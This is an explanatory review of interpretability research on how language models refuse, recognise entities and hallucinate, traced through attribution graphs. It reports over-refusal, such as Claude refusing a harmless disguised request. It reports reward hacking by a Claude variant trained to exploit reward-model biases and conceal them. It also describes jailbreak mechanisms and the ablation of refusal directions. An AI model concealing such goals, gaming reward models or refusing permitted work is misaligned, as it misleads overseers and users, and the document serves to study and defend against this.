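Steering had different effects in Gemma than in Claude. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown entity" feature, the model declined nearly all of them. The same intervention also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player, whereas the corresponding intervention failed in Claude. Strengthening the "known entity" feature reduced refusals only slightly, while the corresponding change in Claude readily produced hallucinations. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter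 Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Attention could explain part of this difference. In Gemma, some attention heads move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown entity" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The model then has less information to answer with. The experiments on Claude normally held attention patterns fixed, which would block this effect. Repeating the failed Jordan experiment with attention free to change would test this explanation. Gemma and Claude may also work differently.

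Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a signal about the answer itself. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, they compared questions the model answered correctly with those it answered wrongly, leaving out refusals. One feature, which is also active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", tended to be more active before errors. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it answered wrongly, the feature would identify which was which about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this could again reflect how familiar the model is with the entity, since models make more errors about obscure entities. But the result suggests that a model can have a signal of uncertainty and still answer.

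### Not every model declines by default

Ferrando and colleagues found their features with dictionaries trained on the base model, the version Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant, but the features still affected refusals in the chat version. They suggest that the later training reused an existing way of recognising entities. If so, a model's default could depend on how its developers connected this recognition to declining to answer.

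*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) offers some support for this. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model often gave confident wrong answers about obscure facts from before that date.

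Kazei then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features. One was active on every refusal and promoted the word "As", which typically began phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". No comparable feature marked the invented answers. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and that declining is the special state, the opposite of the account for Claude.

The search covered only one dictionary, which was trained on the base model and captured about half of the variation in the model's internal state, so it could have missed a signal for invented answers in the other half. Still, the behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strong default of declining. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Its training included refusals for questions that the model tended to get confidently wrong, and Kazei found no equivalent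 in the published descriptions of Qwen3 or Gemma. This difference fits the idea that later training sets the default, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that Llama uses the same circuit as Claude.

Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that the first word of a reply is an unreliable sign of whether the model will refuse. Pushing Qwen towards refusal made 97% of its wrong answers begin with typical refusal wording, but only 30% became actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing it to begin with the same word, without changing its internal state, had about the same result. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The intervention changed how replies opened, but it didn't reveal hidden knowledge or remove existing knowledge.

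The 54% chance of "I" on the Jordan question also measures how a reply begins. Claude is probably more likely to decline after its usual "I apologize" than Qwen is after "As", but the figure alone can't show that. The longer samples for Karpathy and Batson are better evidence.

A similar mechanism may operate when a model is asked whether it notices an added concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes features in an open model given this test that are active before words of denial, such as an emphatic "no". Adding a concept suppressed these features, and the model's replies became more assertive. The paper offers the connection to introspection as a hypothesis. As in Claude's circuit, evidence seems to switch off a negative answer.

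None of these studies traced the full path proposed for Claude, in which dialogue features activate "can't answer" features and a known name suppresses them. Results from the open models support the parts about recognising entities much better than the claim that declining is the default.

### A planted goal tied to the assistant role

Claude's default of declining to answer depends on features that are active whenever Claude acts as an assistant. In the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit reward models' biases, the study of hidden goals found a second set of features tied to the assistant role.

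Marks and colleagues created this variant in two stages. They first trained Claude on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found odd biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained it in dialogues to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit the biases that this second stage had never rewarded more often, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, not just a list of habits.

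Lindsey and colleagues trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for the variant, using text that included the invented documents but no dialogues. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the Oxford study or its biases. The researchers then tested 100 short questions and statements, both as plain text and formatted as dialogues. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but on only one plain prompt, a request for a poem (one of the biases concerns poems). Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and on at most 3% of the plain prompts.

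The researchers had assumed that the model would represent the goal only where it was relevant, and were surprised that the goal was always present. They suspect that attaching the whole idea of reward-model biases to the assistant role was the simplest solution for the model to learn during training.

To see whether these features affect behaviour, they suppressed the whole group at −10×:

| Request | Habit | Rewarded in training? | Before | After |
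|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem itself | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Tells the user to call 911 about crimes | No | 42% | 6% |
| A list of top law schools | Urges the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The first and second rows are the most informative. Nobody had rewarded the model for these habits, so the results support the idea that a general representation of the biases produces them. However, the evidence covers only two requests, and the law-school figures come from 50 samples each.

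Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". This habit worked differently, since the bias features contributed only weakly to the answer in the graph. Stronger paths ran directly to "chocolate" from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs. Lindsey and colleagues think that training, which had rewarded the habit, created a fixed link from recipes to chocolate alongside the more general mechanism. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "Vegetables". Either the weaker path mattered more than its size in the graph suggests, or the strong intervention did more than remove that path's contribution.

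The goal in this study was planted, and the researchers looking for it knew what it was. They had also trained their transcoder on documents that described the biases in detail, which made it much more likely to have a feature for those biases. Someone looking for an unknown goal in an ordinary model would have neither advantage.

Comparing dialogues with plain prompts could still be useful because it doesn't require knowing the model's goal. An investigator could compare every feature this way and inspect those that are active in nearly all dialogues but seldom elsewhere. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these should include the features that make it decline to answer by default. Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting features tied to the assistant role to audit models, but in this study they did not try it on a model whose goal they didn't know.

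## Refusing harmful requests

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines the question about Michael Batkin because it doesn't know the answer. It also declines requests that it could easily fulfil but that might cause harm. Lindsey and colleagues studied one such refusal by asking Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refused, although it would write an advertisement for either product alone. It has to infer the danger from the combination, as it infers Texas from Dallas.

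### From two products to a refusal

The graph shows how the model arrives at the word "I", which usually begins Claude's refusals. Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing such chemicals. This group and the features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant activate a general "harmful request" group. That group activates features for an assistant's refusal, which in turn activate features for saying "I" at the start of a refusal. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the boundaries between these last three groups are fuzzy in practice.

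Another group of features represents an assistant warning a user. The assistant and refusal features suppress this group. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, pushed Claude so strongly towards its standard apology that it apologizes instead of giving a warning, which would also have been appropriate.

They then suppressed three parts of the graph in Claude itself, at −2 or −3 times normal activity, and recorded the most likely reply each time:

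| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of the mixture | Refusal and warning features weaken | The advertisement, followed later by a warning |
| Harmful request | Refusal weakens, but the knowledge of the danger remains | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| User and assistant | Refusal weakens and no longer holds back the warning | An immediate warning |

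The warning in the first row came late because the researchers suppressed the danger features only in the prompt. Those features could become active again once Claude had written the names of the two products itself.

These results are good evidence for the graph because the three replies differ as it predicts. The interventions were also much weaker than the −10× and −20× ones in the hallucination study. However, the results cover a single request, with one reply per experiment. A useful further test would be to activate the danger features during a request for an advertisement for bleach alone and see whether Claude refuses.

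### Connections that hold across prompts

To find out whether other refusals use the same "harmful request" features, the researchers turned to global weights, which estimate how features are connected across all text. The starting point is the fixed part of each edge, called a virtual weight:

V_st = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ r_t

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for edges, but the sum omits the routes through attention.

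Because of interference, even two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them. The remedy is to weight each connection by joint activity:

T_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over many tokens, and a_s and a_t are the activities of the source and the target. Suppose the target's activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 2 and 2. Source A has a virtual weight of 5 but is active only on the first two tokens, so the product of its activity and the target's is always zero, and T is 0. Source B has a virtual weight of 0.5 and activities of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average product is (2 + 6) / 4 = 2 and the target's average activity is 1, so T is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1, which ranks source B above source A despite its smaller virtual weight.

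Anthropic's researchers had little direct evidence when they proposed that the unused weights in Claude were interference. They later demonstrated such interference in a single-layer model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changed the model's prediction, it made the prediction worse.

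The researchers also scored every weight by its effect on the model's output, and they regard the joint-activity score as a stand-in for this measure. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect barely worsened the model's predictions. But a few of the weights with large effects were harmful, so a connection with a high score may not be useful.

### Separate harms and a general category

Lindsey and colleagues traced the weighted connections backwards from a general "harmful request" feature to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These specific features are also active outside dialogues. Tracing forwards from the general feature, they found refusal features deeper in the model.

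Anthropic's researchers made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they also had strong global connections to one another.

This is much broader evidence than one advertisement, so the "harmful request" group is unlikely to be peculiar to cleaning products. But it is evidence about graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues report no experiment that suppresses the recurring features across the 200 prompts. The global weights don't replace such an experiment. Joint activity raises them, and features for blackmail and for harmful requests will often be active together simply because they concern similar texts.

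The researchers suggest that Claude learned about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, when a model learns to continue all kinds of text. They think fine-tuning then connected these to general "harmful request" features that trigger a refusal. As evidence, they note that the features for particular harms are mostly active on ordinary text, while the general ones are typically active in dialogues. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features.

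The observation about dictionaries is weak evidence. A dictionary trained on few dialogues has little opportunity to learn features that are active mainly in dialogues, regardless of when the model acquired them. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier in training. The study measured a direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. The direction's cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.155, about twice the 0.070 expected from a matched random comparison. The direction did not get closer to its final form late in pretraining. By contrast, the model's directions for moral content were almost complete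 by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by only about 40 degrees.

This supports the second half of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning builds most of the refusal mechanism. The first half is less certain. Maruyama and Pace's exploratory study of the same model, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found that the directions for seven kinds of harm stayed distinct throughout training but shared a component from very early on. If that is right, pretraining had already partly joined the categories. But some of this structure was present before any training, when it could only reflect the wording of the prompts.

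### One refusal direction or several

Claude's refusal features fall into several loose groups, according to the vectors they write. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. That was a departure from the best-known earlier result, which used a difference between two averages:

r = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

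*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed one direction from the models' activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it. The paper calls this direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimisation instead of taking an average. A direction had to make refusals more likely the more of it they added. Removing it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole cones of directions that qualified, with up to five dimensions:

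r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

The b's are directions at right angles to one another. Any mixture of them affects refusal, as long as none has a negative share.

Several directions can each be necessary for refusal if they belong to successive steps. In Claude's graph, blocking either the "harmful request" features or the later refusal features should prevent the apology. But Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that remain unaffected when researchers intervene on the others. A single sequence of steps can't explain these, because blocking an early step would change the later ones. They are better evidence for separate mechanisms, although an optimised direction may also work through a route that the model rarely uses without intervention.

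In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories. Some categories concerned safety. Others covered incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities, which are closer to what Claude's "can't answer" features respond to. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the directions were related but clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

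Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. The directions differed more when they were removed. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories taken from one dataset.

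Joad and colleagues also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to one kind. The shared core resembles the several dozen recurring features in Claude. This finding explains how both accounts can be partly right, since pushing a model along one direction can control whether it refuses even if many features normally contribute to that decision.

### Recognising harm without refusing

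Because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the direction found from the difference between averages could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal vectors for these requests clustered by how harmful the requests were. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, the vectors clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

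Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by asking models whether a request could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' post about the paper objected that "No" is an ordinary answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words that express refusal in the given context. Their result for harmful requests fits this explanation, because adding the refusal direction produced "No" even though the correct answer was "Certainly".

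The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary with the kind of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. This matches the mechanism proposed for Claude, in which many specific features lead to a common refusal.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation across layers in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction. The two can still be connected, because a layer can detect one direction and write another, as Claude's features do when "harmful request" activates refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the internal state between matched requests and found that refusal depended on a signal of harm, but not on most of the model's representation of morality. The other model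 families gave mixed results, and in Llama refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases.

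Goel and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads that normally pick out the correct answer. Harm-detection features at earlier tokens and a "refuse and redirect" feature at the current token together reduced these heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, perhaps because Claude spreads its assessment of harm over many features. The base model answered every question correctly despite the stated purpose, so this behaviour must have appeared during fine-tuning. These results are preliminary, but they show that harm detection and refusal are distinct features that interact through attention, an interaction that attribution graphs leave out.

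If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack can target either. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make such attacks harder.

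The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied worked by delaying Claude's recognition that the request was harmful. Claude pieced together a disguised word without representing what it meant, and recognised the harm only after it had begun to answer. Even then, it usually began to refuse only after finishing a sentence.

Claude can also refuse harmless requests. In another issue of *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) traced its refusal of a differently disguised request. The word that made the request harmful contributed little to the refusal in the graph, which suggested that Claude would refuse without it. They replaced the word to make the request harmless, and Claude still refused, describing the request as if it were the harmful one. The graph helped them discover a mistake they hadn't expected, but it couldn't explain the mistake because tracing back what had activated the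 "harmful request" features led mostly to error nodes.

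## Which failures and partial results the papers reported

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They call the published examples success cases and say that even these findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the estimate can tell a reader

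The figure is a valuable warning because the people who estimated it had built the method and were still unsatisfied about three times out of four. A reader of ten detailed case studies in a row would probably not guess this.

The reported success rate of about a quarter is weak evidence of how often the method works in general, because the papers don't say how many prompts the team tried. If the team had succeeded on ten of 40 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, even if the prompts were a random sample. They probably weren't, since researchers tend to choose prompts they expect to be interesting or manageable.

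An average can also hide large differences between tasks. If the team had tried equal numbers of short factual questions and long reasoning problems, a rate of one quarter could mean success on half of the factual questions and none of the reasoning problems.

The paper gives no criterion for "satisfying", so the label depends on the reader's judgment. The one-quarter figure is not an accuracy rate, because a clear and surprising graph can still be unfaithful to the model. The other graphs weren't necessarily wrong, since an accurate graph can be too uninteresting to count as satisfying.

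To get a more reliable number, the team would have to choose the prompts in advance. Two people could then explain each graph independently, and the team could count how often their explanations agreed and correctly predicted the result of an intervention.

### When attention does the interesting work

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges are correct but uninformative, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given and so can't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

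In this case, researchers already had a good idea of the answer from small models. Attention heads called induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, so at the second "Aunt" they attend to the word after the first "Aunt". Because older methods could reveal this, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backward.

The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude chose option B, 1945. In the graph, this answer traced back to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but the step where the model identified 1945 as correct was missing. The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer.

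The authors report that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. It also left gaps in the published case studies. For example, the graph for the cosine problem doesn't show why Claude attended to the user's hint.

In the jailbreak study, the result of one experiment depended on whether attention patterns were held fixed. Claude had begun to comply with the disguised request, then changed course at the start of a new sentence with the word "However". Features for the start of a sentence seemed to help it refuse. When the researchers set these features to zero and held attention patterns fixed, Claude mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly, but when they let attention respond to the change, it went on complying.

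In this case, the result depended on whether attention could change, and most of the other interventions held attention fixed.

### What the transcoder misses or divides too finely

The example for error nodes is a harmful request disguised with garbled spelling. Claude refused it, and features related to refusal were active where its reply began. But the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features, because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. That many error nodes is unsurprising, because the researchers had trained the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on very different text. Questions about obscure people or things cause the same problem.

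Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even if the cross-layer transcoder has the right ones. In the jailbreak, Claude wrote out the disguised word and didn't immediately refuse. A graph could explain the words it wrote, but not why the features for refusing stayed inactive.

The researchers had to search for suitable features by hand. They found two likely candidates, but these were only about 30% and 10% as active as when a user made the same request openly. After comparing graphs, they hypothesised that Claude had recognised the subject but had not connected it with what the user wanted done. They then activated a feature for the complete request at ten times the level it reached later. This activated "harmful request" features and could make Claude refuse at once, but only when they let the attention patterns change.

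That is a good result, but it required a hypothesis about which missing features mattered. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding such features without a hypothesis by looking for those "one ablation away" from being active, meaning they would switch on if researchers removed a single other feature.

Other features are too specific. No feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". If Claude uses the same mechanism on two prompts, but through features that represent different parts of one concept, the two graphs may have no features in common. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of sharing they observed as a lower bound on generality.

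A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some cases from a broader one. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The label "US cities" would then be wrong for those two.

The researchers' most useful admission may be that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from example texts alone. They found these mistakes by studying addition, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums. They had mistaken the "6 plus 9" lookup feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts. They had also confused features that differed in precision. They ask how much worse such errors must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", where no complete check exists.

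### Graphs that nobody can summarise

Graphs for longer or more complex prompts may be impossible to understand. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this by asking readers to imagine one of the published graphs at ten times the size and without labels. The papers don't include a specific graph that was too large for the team to understand.

Anthropic's researchers had not scaled the method to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph. The limit is partly due to engineering, but longer prompts also tend to produce graphs with more steps, and the method loses information at each step. Each graph also explains only one output token, so if a model's reasoning extends over several paragraphs, it may not be clear which token to examine.

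The published graphs are easier to read than the ones the researchers started with. Lindsey and colleagues explain in an appendix that they marked important nodes by hand so that pruning would keep them. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one node per token, which makes the unexplained part take up less of the picture but doesn't reduce the influence of the errors.

### What readers can and can't check

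Some failures come with a prompt and a graph that readers can inspect, while others get only a sentence. This table separates them from the information that the authors didn't provide:

| Level of disclosure | Failure or missing information | What the papers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with an example | Frozen attention | The "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice graphs |
| Shown with an example | Error nodes | The graph for the garbled request |
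| Shown with an example | Inactive features | The jailbreak, where the graph can't explain the delayed refusal |
| Shown with an example | Over-specific features | The twelve "during" prompts |
| Shown with an example | An experiment that contradicted the graph | Activating "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline |
| Only stated | No planned word found | A footnote that puts planned words in about half of the poems |
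| Only stated | Long prompts and long internal reasoning | A limit of about a hundred tokens |
| Only stated | Reasoning without one decisive token | A brief description |
| Only stated | Graphs too complex to understand | An estimate of the time a graph can take |
| Not given | The number of prompts tried and a list of the failures | The estimate of a quarter |
| Not given | Success rates for each task | Nothing |
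| Not given | Claude's weights and its CLT | Training advice, the pruning method and code for the graph viewer |

The authors say that failed experiments like the one on unknown names were uncommon in their case studies, but don't give a count. They measured how the replacement model drifts from the original, mainly on the 18-layer research model.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to withhold the weights of a model it was selling. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have been of little use without them, because its features are computed from the model's internal activity. But the company could have published a list of failed prompts without revealing anything about the weights, and the list would have let readers see which tasks the successful quarter of prompts came from.

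Anthropic has since released a public demo of HeadVis, a tool that shows what individual attention heads do across many texts. The demo includes some of the heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic describes the tool on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for interpretability research.

### Tracing why a head attends

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap left by frozen attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and higher scores attract more attention. The score depends on the internal vectors at two positions:

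score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the vector at the token that is looking back (the query), x_k is the vector at a token it might attend to (the key), and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If the researchers write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms for biases and errors

The a's and b's are the activities of the features at the query and key positions, and the d's are their directions. If a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the head's matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank them by size and inspect the largest.

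They also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. In a CLT graph, an edge can pass through a different head at every layer. With ten heads per layer and the option to bypass them, five layers allow 11⁵, or 161,051, routes. To avoid this, the team replaced the CLT with a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and can pass through only one head at a time.

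One drawback is that edges passing through an MLP layer are no longer linear. The team had also tried multitoken transcoders, which another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes. Each feature in these transcoders has its own mixture of the model's existing attention patterns. According to Kamath and colleagues, multitoken transcoders accumulated larger errors from layer to layer, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

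On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method showed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads look for a title before a name and copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads look both for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the scores of selected heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

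The researchers had to change so many attention heads partly because other heads seem to compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. The account also leaves out word order, which the model would presumably need to choose the most recently mentioned of several aunts.

For the multiple-choice question, the method explained how Claude found the option it had marked as correct, but only partly how it had come to mark it. The researchers found attention heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. They tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The graph suggests that Claude marked 1945 as correct by combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error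 nodes hid the details.

The work also filled a gap in the study of antonyms by showing that a limited set of attention heads turns "small" into "large", guided in part by features for opposites. When the researchers suppressed those features on the French prompt, Claude gave synonyms of "petit" instead.

Claude answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected it to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18+5=23.

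Attention is divided among tokens, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues describe a remaining weakness in their method, which lists the negative contributions to these scores but leaves a person to pick out the important ones.

### Attention nodes in an open model

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University took a different approach in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). A model may spread one attention function over several heads, much as it spreads a concept over several neurons. The paper introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. In automated tests, the heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features.

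OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that anyone can now make attribution graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to where it attends.

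Neuronpedia's attention nodes let researchers outside Anthropic see why a model attends to particular tokens, though in a much smaller model than Claude. Neuronpedia introduced the feature with a new graph for the Dallas question. That prompt is a poor test because Anthropic's original method had already worked on it without attention nodes. The "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice prompts would better show how much the nodes add.

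### Combining graphs from many prompts

Even with better attention nodes, an attribution graph covers only one prompt. In the joint post of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compare these graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The researchers propose merging graphs from many prompts automatically, or training new replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs, including the geometry that transcoders tend to break up.

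*Circuit-Diff* (2026) offers one way of merging, for a single fact expressed in several wordings. The method measures how strongly each feature responds to an edit of the fact. Token positions differ between wordings, so it adds up a feature's scores across all positions in a prompt. It then divides by the prompt's median and discards features that move in opposite directions on different prompts. The remaining scores Φ are combined over m prompts:

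combined score = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which features rank as most important. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four wordings, while feature B scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, A's combined score is 1 and B's is 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks first. With ρ = 2, A's combined score is still 1 but B's is 2, so the feature with one strong response ranks first.

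Combining several wordings of a fact should make the result depend less on any one of them. But the method relies on the same feature being active across wordings, and the "during" prompts suggest that this often won't happen in a large dictionary. If a concept has a different feature for each wording, all of those features will look like feature B. The method also covers only one fact, so it is still far from a general account of how a model recalls facts.

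Comparing hundreds of graphs also requires a faster way to group features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions, and tests this on questions about capitals. In its graph of the Dallas question for Llama 3.1 8B, one group is labeled "Dallas Texas". That label may merge the two concepts that matter most for showing a separate step through Texas.

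In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the feature descriptions and asked it to group the features. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, its groups included one for the intermediate concept. This evidence is much broader than a single example about Dallas, but finding such a group doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. A survey like this could supply a known set of prompts chosen without regard to their graphs, which Anthropic's estimate lacks. It would still need a criterion for success, because "interesting", as judged by a language model, is no better defined than "satisfying", as judged by a researcher.

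## How outside researchers rebuilt the method and judged the work

No outside researcher has repeated the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments, because they require the model's weights. People can inspect the published Haiku graphs on Neuronpedia, but only Anthropic could make a graph for a new prompt or run another intervention. Outsiders could still rebuild the method and apply it to open models.

Repeating the experiments would test the claims about Claude, whereas rebuilding the method tests whether the procedure gives sensible results when other people use it and whether other models contain similar mechanisms. If a small model doesn't plan its rhymes, that is no evidence against the finding that Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit". Finding a Texas step in Gemma doesn't confirm the one in Claude either, although it makes it more likely that the method finds something real.

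### The released software

Two months after the papers, on 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it through Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research built a version for Neuronpedia that requires no programming. Users type a prompt, get a graph a few seconds later and can group its features into supernodes. They had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025) and more than 7,000 by August.

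Earlier open-source tools for feature circuits handled models of up to 2 billion parameters and required users to construct a dataset first. The library by Hanna and colleagues handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and works from a single prompt. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps the features' output vectors on disk and loads them as needed. This lets Gemma 2 2B fit on a machine Google offers for free.

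By default, circuit-tracer intervenes by iterative patching, which lets features inside the altered layers respond to the change. The Claude studies mostly used constrained patching, which prevents this, so the same intervention strength can have different effects under the two methods.

The research group EleutherAI released a separate library for attribution graphs, called Attribute, and another for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on few chips. Training normally uses recorded activity from the model, and recording every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens takes up more than 130 terabytes. EleutherAI's training library computes the activity as needed instead of storing it. The data therefore can't be shuffled, and training is less stable, but the lack of shuffling seems to have little effect on the final result.

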